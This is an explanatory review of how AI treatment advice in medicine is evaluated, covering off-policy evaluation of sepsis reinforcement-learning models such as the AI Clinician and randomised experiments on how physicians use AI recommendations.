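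A model can also order unnecessary care and miss necessary care for the same patient. The NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues scored these errors separately. Its "completeness" score, the share of highly appropriate actions a model recommended, ranged from 28.2% to 67.1%, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. Its "restraint" score measured how well models avoided care of doubtful value. An expensive plan can therefore still omit essential care.

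Many of the added test panels are probably not worth ordering, but the cost study can't show what proportion. It priced only what physicians documented, and a note may leave out a test the patient had last month. The total also includes both useful and useless tests. To separate them, someone has to judge each added order for the particular patient, as the NOHARM panel did.

### Finding out which explanation is right

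Researchers can rule out some explanations with simple checks before asking a panel for its opinion. For the woman with the urinary infection, they would first look for a culture in the laboratory's records. If there is one, the note was incomplete and there was no disagreement. They could then rerun the model with the transcript of the visit. If it no longer recommends a culture once the input includes that her last infection was four years ago, it had lacked a fact that the physician knew. A log showing whether the physician opened the AI's advice would help researchers tell whether the physician overrode it or decided independently.

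| Explanation | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The note is incomplete | Orders, prescriptions or a recording show that the physician did what the note leaves out |
| The model was wrong | Its plan changes when it receives the missing facts, or blinded experts with the full record reject it |
| The physician was wrong | Blinded experts reject the physician's plan after seeing everything the physician knew |
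| Both plans are acceptable | Blinded experts accept both, or remain divided after seeing the full record |

It also helps to ask the treating physician for a reason, preferably on the same day, although people tend to defend decisions they have already made. None of these checks is conclusive, since even an expert panel can make the same mistake as the physician.

A second physician who examines the patient can learn facts that no record contains. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) arranged such examinations at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Academic physicians separately reviewed some of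 the notes, which allows a comparison between physicians who met the patient and physicians who only read about the visit.

The researchers also tested patients for common conditions, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on any physician's opinion. If only one plan treats an infection, a reliable test can show whether the patient had it. If the plans choose different but suitable drugs, the test can't show which would have helped the patient more.

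## Can records of past treatment show that a model's advice is better?

The records of thousands of past patients might show which of two suitable drugs would have helped a patient more, which a laboratory test can't do. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how patients would have fared under a model's advice, even though physicians chose the treatments themselves. The "policy" is a rule that assigns a treatment to every condition a patient may be in. The method costs little and puts nobody at risk. Researchers have used it to study sepsis dosing because intensive care units record doses and measurements around the clock and physicians vary widely in the fluids and vasopressors they give.

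### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician learned which doses to recommend by reinforcement learning, which represents an illness as a series of states, with a choice of actions in each state and a reward or penalty for what follows.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied this method to 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups, which served as the states. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The policy received +100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The software could choose only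 actions that physicians had taken fairly often in the same state.

The resulting policy recommended less fluid than physicians gave and used vasopressors more often. The researchers tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations, and it rose the further the doses were above or below them. The off-policy estimate also favoured the AI Clinician, with a median value of 84.5 points compared with 56.9 for the physicians.

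That estimate is too good to be credible. On this scale, 84.5 points corresponds to a death rate of about 8% or less, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The policy would have had to halve deaths by adjusting the doses of two familiar treatments. Yet according to the paper, all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

### Weighted importance sampling

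The estimate came from weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the model would have chosen:

weight of a patient's course = product, over all decisions, of (model's probability of the action taken ÷ physicians' probability of that action)

estimated outcome = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

The physicians' probability is how often they took that action for patients in the same recorded condition. Dividing by it corrects for physicians giving some treatments mainly to certain kinds of patient.

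Suppose 200 patients have sepsis, and half of them are severely ill. Physicians mostly give a drug to the severely ill patients. The drug lowers the death rate by ten percentage points in both groups:

| Patients | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, drug given | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Severely ill, no drug | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill, drug given | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Mildly ill, no drug | 80 | 16 (20%) |

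If a model recommends the drug for everyone, a severely ill patient who received it has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and a mildly ill patient who received it has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Untreated patients have a weight of zero. The estimated death rate is (1.25 × 32 + 5 × 2) ÷ 200, or 25%, which is correct. The same calculation gives 35% for a model that never recommends the drug.

Now suppose the physicians could see who was severely ill but the record doesn't show it. Every patient then appears to have had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so all the treated patients get the same weight. The estimated death rate becomes 34% if everyone gets the drug and 26% if no one does. Since 30% of the patients actually died, withholding a life-saving drug from everyone now appears better than what the physicians did.

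### What the physician saw and the data lack

Confounding of this kind is hard to rule out in real records. A physician may act on a patient's cold, mottled skin, which no monitor records. Habli and colleagues give the example of a clinician who ignores an extremely abnormal blood result because the sample was probably faulty, while the software treats the number as accurate. Statistical tests can't show that a dataset contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so researchers have to ask clinicians what might be missing.

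As in the Korean liver cancer study, confounding can make patients seem to do best when their doctors agree with a model. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a sepsis policy on data from the same Boston hospital and plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero, as if patients had benefited from treatment that matched the policy.

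They then drew the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Under the no-treatment policy, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other policies gave similar curves because most of their recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses in the data, so the gap mainly reflected the dose received.

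Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote that analysis, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper. The AI Clinician's mortality curve is therefore weak evidence for its advice. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues later acknowledged another flaw in the curve. It averaged the differences between each patient's actual and recommended doses over time, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and then a litre less counted as a perfect match.

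### How many patients the estimate rests on

Even with complete records, most patients contribute little to the estimate. A model that always recommends a single action has a probability of zero for every other action, so one mismatch reduces the weight of a patient's whole course to zero. The effective sample size shows how much information is left:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

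If 100 patients each have a weight of 1 and another patient has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one patient has half of the total weight.

Gottesman and colleagues used a more generous measure, counting every patient whose weight was above zero, but only 25 of their 3,855 test patients qualified under the learned policy. The number rose only to 167 when they evaluated a policy that always took the physicians' most common action, which is about as close to ordinary practice as a fixed policy can get. The 25 patients who matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients.

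Even when a model usually agrees with physicians, few long courses of treatment match its advice throughout. The model that Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated in 2026 matched physicians on 67.6% of fluid decisions. If a fixed policy matched at that rate and each decision were independent, 0.676¹⁰, or about 2%, of ten-decision courses would match completely. That would be about 138 of the study's 6,928 patients if each had ten decisions. Patients in the dataset averaged 30 decisions, and at that length the expected number of complete matches would be well below one.

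A stable patient may need the same treatment for days, so real decisions aren't independent, and more courses would match than this calculation suggests. But many of the extra matches would be easy cases, which provide little evidence of whether the model can handle hard ones.

Researchers can keep more patients in the calculation by assuming that the model sometimes departs from its own recommendation. The AI Clinician's developers assumed that it would take its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Each mismatch between the recommended action and the treatment given then reduces a patient's weight instead of setting it to zero. This makes it possible to calculate the estimate, but patients with many mismatches still add almost nothing to it.

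### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known critique is *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Jeter, Josef and colleagues at Emory University and Georgia Tech (2019). It highlighted a result in the original paper. In most of the 500 versions of the model that the developers built, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored better than the physicians. The critics asked how leaving patients with sepsis untreated could be better on average.

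The developers replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy used only patients who had received neither drug, who were the healthiest. This explains the result well, but it also means that the method can rank a dangerous policy above physicians. They added that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than physicians gave. That rules out a bias from using only untreated patients, but a subtler bias could still favour the AI Clinician, because most of the vasopressor doses it recommended were low, and patients on low doses tend to be less ill than those on high doses.

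Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of 15 hours while their model recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that the critics had picked a single odd case. The patient's physicians had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours.

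The objection is fair, and the example is weak evidence about the original AI Clinician. The worry is still reasonable, because Gottesman and colleagues had found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the software rated options that physicians rarely tried as potentially better.

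Another criticism was that a patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a single four-hour step. The averaged record may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, from which the software could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. The developers accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise with the available data.

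The two sides came closest to agreeing about cases where the model and the physicians disagree. The critics complained that the evaluation ignores difficult cases in which the model departs from what physicians did. The developers agreed that little can be inferred from such cases, whether the model or the physician was right, but saw no sign that this favoured the AI Clinician. They noted that physicians had taken its recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But an action taken 5% of the time is still rare, and each match on one multiplies a patient's weight by about 20, so a few patients can dominate the result. The estimate is therefore least reliable where a better policy would differ most from current practice.

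The developers also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) that the developers were by then evaluating it prospectively.

### An advantage that disappears in complex cases

The model in Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 study is simpler. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. This makes the advice itself subject to confounding. In one example from the study, the model recommended stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors because similar patients treated this way had the lowest risk of death. Physicians usually wean patients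 who are already recovering, so that recovery, rather than the treatment, may explain the low death rate.

The researchers used weighted importance sampling to compare the model with the physicians who had treated the 6,928 patients. Survival scored +15 and death −15, with small adjustments as the patient's organ function improved or worsened. They also looked separately at four overlapping groups of complex cases. A positive difference favours the model:

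| Patients | Share of all patients | Difference in value (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Very different treatments seemed plausible | 39.9% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Many treatments seemed plausible | 15.9% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or test groups | 21.1% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| High overall severity score | 26.3% | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

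The model's overall advantage was statistically significant but again suspiciously large. If it came entirely from survival, it would mean roughly ten more survivors per 100 patients.

The model's advantage over physicians disappeared in three of the four complex groups. In two of them, patients with very different plausible treatments and patients with many abnormal results, the model did significantly worse relative to physicians than in the remaining patients. The intervals for all the complex groups include zero, so the study doesn't establish that the model was worse than physicians in any of them. Severity alone did not reduce the advantage, so Sivaraman and colleagues attributed the loss to the complexity of the decisions.

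That is plausible, but the estimate itself may also be less accurate in complex cases, because physicians probably rely more on facts that the data lack. In the randomised experiment described in the next section, the expert panel's ratings suggest a real weakness in the model, since always following it would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8% of decisions. However, the experiment's six cases were deliberately difficult, and the panel judged likely benefit rather than observing it.

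Another limitation is that the calculation weights each four-hour period by how closely treatment had matched the model's advice up to that point, but counts everything that happened to the patient afterwards. If a patient's treatment matched the advice on Monday but was quite different on Tuesday, the final outcome reflects both.

### Adding physicians' judgement

Physicians can fill some of the gaps by estimating what would have happened under treatments the patients did not receive. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows that adding these estimates to the data as if they were extra patients gives the wrong answer.

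Suppose Anna and Ben represent two equally common kinds of patient, and both receive a drug that has no effect on survival. Patients like Anna always survive, and patients like Ben always die. A physician correctly judges that Anna would have survived without the drug. If researchers add this opinion to the data as a third patient, patients like Anna seem twice as common as patients like Ben. The researchers would then estimate a 67% survival rate for a policy that withholds the drug from patients like Anna, when the true rate is 50%. Tang and Wiens fix this by splitting each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the physician's opinion, so that Anna still counts as one person.

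The corrected method outperformed ordinary importance sampling in toy problems and a simulator inspired by healthcare, even when some of the opinions were wrong or missing. The tests did not include real patients. For a series of decisions, the ideal version requires the physician to predict the patient's whole future course if the model chose the treatments from that point on, which is much harder than judging whether a dose seems sensible. Experts disagree even on the easier task. When Sivaraman and colleagues' panel rated 88 treatment options from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), the five members had to discuss 28 of them because their scores were more than three points apart.

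Physicians can instead define actions that are nearly always dangerous and count how often a model recommends them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, using expert opinion and published research to choose four hazards:

| Hazard | How often physicians did it when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 53.7% |
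| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37.4% |

This test doesn't require anyone to estimate what would have happened to the patient. Across 984,269 decision points, physicians took one of the hazardous actions 21,489 times and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. The researchers then retrained the software with a 30-point penalty for each hazard, which lowered the count to 18,929. They had trained the new version to avoid the actions they were counting, so some reduction was to be expected.

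The physicians may have had good reasons for the decisions behind their high rates. They more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, for whom waiting may have been reasonable. Some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. The test also covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so a model could pass it and still give poor advice in ordinary situations.

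The hazard counts also cast doubt on the off-policy estimates in the same study. Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 0 for physicians. On the 2018 scale, that would mean almost no deaths under the software and about 50% under physicians, although only 18.9% of the patients in the original Boston data had died within 90 days. The hazard test is narrower but gave a more believable result, with the software recommending hazardous actions only about 7% less often than physicians took them.

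### Vasopressin and the state of the field

More recently, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*). Their data covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. They trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the rest (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025). The model's advice can differ from a doctor's decision in fewer ways when the choice is whether to start one drug than when it is among 25 dose combinations, so more patients' treatment can match the advice.

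The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas physicians had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. According to a summary by Lesnick, patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Lesnick found the study interesting but not a reason to change practice.

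This effect is more believable than the AI Clinician's, and the study tested it in several independent datasets. But the study still compares patients whose physicians happened to agree with the model to patients whose physicians did not. Physicians may have added vasopressin late, at high norepinephrine doses, because those patients were deteriorating in ways the records captured poorly. Testing at more hospitals doesn't remove this problem if physicians everywhere respond to the same unrecorded signs. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah similarly cautions that the study doesn't show that the software chooses better than clinicians do.

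The Bottom Line's *OVISS* points out that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin, including VASST and VANISH, found no significant reduction in deaths. A drug can fail to help on average and still help patients who get it at the right moment, so these trials don't directly contradict the new result. But they make it harder to accept a survival benefit without a trial of the model's timing rule.

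Researchers still rely on the same kind of evidence for other drugs. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports that mortality was lowest in patients whose treatment matched its model's advice. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, from 2026, is another retrospective study. Sivaraman and colleagues say that previous studies judged recommendations in aggregate and without involving clinicians. They cite, among other work, a 2026 scoping review of reinforcement learning in sepsis by Tang, Sun and others.

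Gottesman and colleagues recommend using such records more modestly, to find small changes to current practice that are worth testing. Earlier vasopressin is a good candidate, and the researchers plan to introduce their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*. If hospitals then simply compare patients whose physicians followed the advice with those whose physicians did not, the same confounding will return. They could avoid it by randomly choosing which patients' physicians see the advice.

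## What do physicians do with a suggested treatment?

Physicians often follow only part of a suggested treatment. They may move partway towards a recommended dose, or add a few items from an AI plan to their own. Researchers study this by randomly choosing which physicians or cases get advice, which avoids the confounding that affects hospital records. Nearly all of these experiments use vignettes rather than real patients, so they measure what physicians decide, not whether patients recover.

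### How far an AI dose shifts a prescription

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to set a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 of 24 cases. Some cases came without advice. Others came with the doses that fellow doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses and a simple explanation of which patient data had most influenced those doses.

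The researchers compared these prescriptions with those of doctors who had seen the same patients without advice:

| Advice shown | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

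The AI's doses changed prescriptions significantly, and the explanation made no clear difference. Other doctors' doses had no significant effect.

These figures measure the size of the shift in prescriptions but not its direction, because the researchers counted 50 ml more and 50 ml less as the same shift. Two groups of doctors who received no advice would also differ somewhat on this measure, so part of the 90 ml is probably ordinary variation between doctors.

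The figures also don't show that doctors trust an AI more than they trust their peers, because the peers' doses differed in size from the AI's. The peers' doses were real prescriptions and presumably close to what the participants would have chosen anyway, so the participants had little reason to change.

Advice also affected how much doctors' prescriptions varied. They varied more when the suggested dose was higher than doctors usually chose without advice, perhaps because some doctors followed the suggestion and others kept to the dose they would have chosen anyway. They varied less when the suggested dose was lower. A hospital that hopes to standardise treatment with such a system could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

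The doctors' opinions of AI were a poor guide to their behaviour. After the experiment, doctors in training rated their likelihood of using an AI system for sepsis prescriptions at an average of 2.55 out of 5, and senior doctors at 2.16, although the AI's doses had just influenced their own. Attitudes to AI before the experiment and years of experience were almost unrelated to how closely a doctor followed the advice. The strongest correlation, −0.086, explains less than 1% of the variation.

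The experiment measured only how much the AI influenced doctors' doses. It couldn't show whether a shift towards the AI's dose was an improvement or a mistake, because doctors don't agree on the right doses for such patients.

### Following, rejecting and delaying parts of the advice

A prescription alone doesn't show how the doctor arrived at it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and others studied 24 intensive care clinicians as they used an AI system to help make decisions about real sepsis cases. The clinicians sometimes ignored the advice and sometimes trusted it, but they often chose which parts to follow, reject or delay, which the researchers call negotiation.

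Suppose the AI recommends stopping fluids and starting a vasopressor. A physician might stop the fluids but hold off on the vasopressor for an hour to see whether blood pressure recovers. Software that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would probably log this as an override, although the advice changed half of the plan. If the physician starts the vasopressor an hour later, the log may not link that decision to the AI's recommendation.

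Clinicians who negotiate with a suggested plan judge each part before accepting or rejecting it, which seems like good practice, but they can reject a part that was right. To find out whether partial uptake helps, researchers need a reference standard for every plan the clinician could end up with.

### A recommendation, a short list or a warning

The 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues had such a standard. They recruited from lists of 1,691 American critical care physicians, offering $75 for taking part. The analysis covers the 228 of 247 participants who gave complete responses. Most worked at university hospitals, and 78% described themselves as experts in treating sepsis.

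One vignette describes a previously healthy 63-year-old woman who arrives in intensive care with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure is dangerously low, at 71/53, after a litre of fluid. More fluid might raise it, but she is slightly short of breath and has faint crackles in her lungs, a possible sign that fluid is already collecting there. The physician has to choose her treatment for the next four hours.

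Physicians chose from 14 to 16 options in each of four to six deliberately complex cases. Most options combined a choice about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove it) with a choice about vasopressors (none, one or several). The others were conditional plans, such as giving less than a litre and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice. "Recommended Treatment" showed the plan with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" showed two or three plans with low estimated risk, and "Options to Avoid" showed one to three with the highest estimated risk. Every physician also treated one randomly chosen case without advice. A choice counted as optimal if the expert panel rated no other option for that patient higher, so some patients had several optimal treatments.

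The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from poor advice by leaving them more of the thinking. The results went the other way:

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

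No format led to significantly better or worse decisions than physicians made unaided. The Recommended Treatment format came closest to a significant improvement, with 1.69 times the odds of an optimal choice after statistical adjustment (p = 0.077). The study was designed to detect an odds ratio of at least 1.8, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Physicians chose optimally more often with Recommended Treatment than with Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002), which was the only significant difference between formats. This result depends partly on the method of analysis. The researchers had planned to compare the panel's full seven-point ratings, but they compared the share of optimal choices instead because it was easier to interpret. The planned analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.46, which was only just significant (p = 0.049).

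Physicians with Recommended Treatment did significantly better than unaided physicians (odds ratio 2.26, p = 0.008) in a further analysis that counted any "good enough" treatment as a success and adjusted for the quality of the AI's advice. This was one of several variant analyses, and the main comparison was not significant, so the result is better treated as a reason for another trial than as proof of a benefit.

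### One step away from the advice

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, whose expected success rate of 31.8% is about what would result if the AI's plan had been optimal in two of the six cases. Physicians could have beaten that rate by ignoring the AI, but they chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided.

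In another third of decisions, physicians chose what Sivaraman and colleagues call an "adjacent" plan, which matches the recommendation on one axis of the grid and is one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommends no fluid and one vasopressor, up to a litre of fluid with one vasopressor is adjacent, but more than a litre is not, because it is two steps away.

Physicians chose adjacent plans about 33% of the time both with and without the AI, but the effect of the AI depended on the quality of its recommendation. When the recommendation was good, the share of adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, presumably because physicians who would have chosen a plan one step away now chose the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. This rise was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was significant.

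When the AI's advice was poor, plans adjacent to its recommendation were optimal far more often than plans further away. For the woman with the kidney infection, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose an adjacent plan that made vasopressors conditional. The AI could not have recommended that plan because its model did not include conditional treatments.

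The researchers conclude that surprising advice made physicians reassess the patient and then adapt the recommendation. Some comments support this, including one physician's remark that "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven participants said the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of those seven had seen Recommended Treatment.

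The pattern may instead arise because physicians move part of the way towards whatever an AI recommends. Exact matches with the recommendation rose by a similar amount whether it was good or poor, which suggests that physicians could not reliably tell the difference. If the best plan lay between the physicians' usual choice and the AI's poor one, moving halfway would improve the decision even if no one had judged the advice correctly. Six cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. A better test would include patients for whom the best plan lies in the opposite direction from the AI's, so that moving towards the AI's plan would make the decision worse.

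The other formats produced less adaptation. When the list was poor, physicians who saw Options to Consider still chose a listed plan in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% when unaided. Some also disliked having to choose between very different suggestions. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

Options to Avoid could not help much, because unaided physicians chose the plans it would warn against only about 10% of the time. When the AI warned against a good plan, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

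### Working with a language model

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether access to GPT-4 improves physicians' decisions about management. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 American physicians had an hour to work through five cases based on real patients, with new information appearing as each case progressed. All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference work, and half could also use GPT-4.

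Physicians with GPT-4 scored an average of 43.0 out of 100 on rubrics written by experts, compared with 35.7 for those without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, about the same as the physicians who used it, but that comparison is imprecise because GPT-4 produced only 25 answers, five for each case.

Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for time reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 5.4, and adjusting for answer length reduced it to 3.7. The length adjustment may remove too much, because answers with more correct actions are usually longer. Both adjusted benefits remained statistically significant, so extra time and length don't seem to explain the whole effect.

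The rubrics did not penalize wrong answers, so the scores could have hidden harmful advice. A separate review was somewhat reassuring, as reviewers judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. They judged harm highly likely in 4.2% and 2.9%, respectively.

The extra time physicians spent using GPT-4 may itself have helped. Goh and colleagues suggest that using it gave physicians a "time out" to consider the patient's circumstances, and that a future trial should include a group who pause and reconsider without AI. Such a group would also help explain the sepsis results, since some of the physicians involved said the AI had made them think again.

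GPT-4 is now obsolete. Physicians who work with stronger models may miss more of the benefit those models could provide, as the generalists using GPT-5.4 did in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

### Revising a plan after seeing the AI's

In the Google study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care physicians revised their plans in 168 of the 200 cases after seeing the AI's advice. The share of plans that met the guideline standard rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The grade changed in only 57 cases, partly because many of the original plans already had the top grade.

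Physicians mostly added possible diagnoses, tests, drugs, counselling and referrals. They rarely made harmful changes, adding an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases, dropping a required test in 3.5%, and dropping a required treatment, consultation or follow-up in 0.5%.

These additions suited the automated grader, which rewards completeness. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores may partly reflect more thorough documentation rather than better care.

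However, the physicians did not copy everything the AI suggested. Another group of physicians graded AI plans for the same 200 vignettes and gave 79% of them the top grade, a share nine percentage points higher than for the revised plans. Some of that gap is benefit lost by not following the AI, and some may come from physicians sensibly holding back in ways the grader could not reward.

Google has also tested the opposite arrangement, in which the physician starts from the AI's draft. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and others, 2025), a system called g-AMIE interviewed simulated patients by text. Guardrails kept it from giving them individual medical advice. Instead, it drafted a diagnosis and management plan for a primary care physician, who later reviewed the draft and made the final decision. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician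 assistants and another group of primary care physicians did the same interviews under the same restrictions and wrote their own drafts.

Across 60 scenarios, g-AMIE's drafts were better than those of both groups of clinicians, and reviewing physicians made better final decisions with them. This is good evidence that a better draft helps the reviewing physician, but weaker evidence that the physician caught the draft's mistakes. A reviewer who approved every draft unchanged would also have made better decisions with g-AMIE. The researchers acknowledge that the arrangement differed from normal practice and probably understated what the clinicians could do.

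Reviewing g-AMIE's work also took less time than physicians had needed to conduct whole consultations in earlier research. AI made physicians slower in the GPT-4 trial, but there they did all of their usual work and consulted the model as well, whereas g-AMIE had already done the interview and written the draft. A clinic may therefore have to choose between speed and an independent opinion, because a physician who writes a plan first, as in the other Google study, loses much of the time that a draft saves.

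### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Physicians seem to rely on AI more when a case is outside their own field. Bergamaschi and colleagues divided their 200 vignettes by the setting in which a patient would normally receive care:

| Setting | Cases | Met the standard before AI | Met the standard after AI | Plan left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% | 13.5% |
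| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% | 7.5% |

Primary care physicians were about three times as likely to leave their plans unchanged in clinic cases as in specialist ones, though the numbers are small (21 unchanged plans in clinic cases and four in specialist cases). They may have trusted the AI more in specialist cases, or their first plans for those cases may just have had more gaps to fill.

Following advice more often in unfamiliar cases helps when the advice is good, and these physicians gained the most in such cases. It is also risky, because the physicians who most need the advice are the least able to check it. However, five of the six plans whose grades fell after AI advice were for clinic cases, which these physicians knew well. Six plans are too few for a firm conclusion, but advice can also make a physician's plan worse in a familiar field.

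This seems to conflict with Nagendran and colleagues' finding that experience made almost no difference to uptake. But all of their participants were intensive care doctors treating sepsis, so even those with few years of practice were working in a familiar setting. Experience may also help less in sepsis, where even senior doctors disagree about treatment.

### Do explanations make a difference?

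Physicians say they want explanations. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, 23 participants asked for a causal explanation of the AI's advice, and 13 wanted references to medical research. The clinicians in the 2023 study generally had more confidence in the AI when it provided explanations. But the explanations Nagendran and colleagues tested did not increase the AI's influence on prescriptions.

These findings are compatible if explanations affect physicians' opinions of a system more than their use of its advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no relationship between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the advice. A developer who asks physicians whether an explanation helped may therefore get a misleading answer.

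The explanations may also have been too basic to persuade anyone. They showed which patient data had most influenced the AI's recommendation, but not why those data pointed to a particular dose. Some doctors said the listed factors made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers, because an AI may be useful precisely when it detects a pattern that doctors don't recognise and will find hard to believe. Another possibility is that the dose alone had already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion.

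A good explanation should make physicians more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice, so higher uptake does not necessarily mean that an explanation worked. The two effects could cancel out in an average, and researchers can detect them only if they know which advice was good. Language models give their reasons in ordinary prose, which may be more persuasive than a list of measurements, but neither the GPT-4 trial nor the Google study of nine physicians compared the same advice with and without reasons.

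### Does it matter who gave the advice?

Internists appear to treat AI and human advice alike. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study, published in October, in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from AI or a human specialist.

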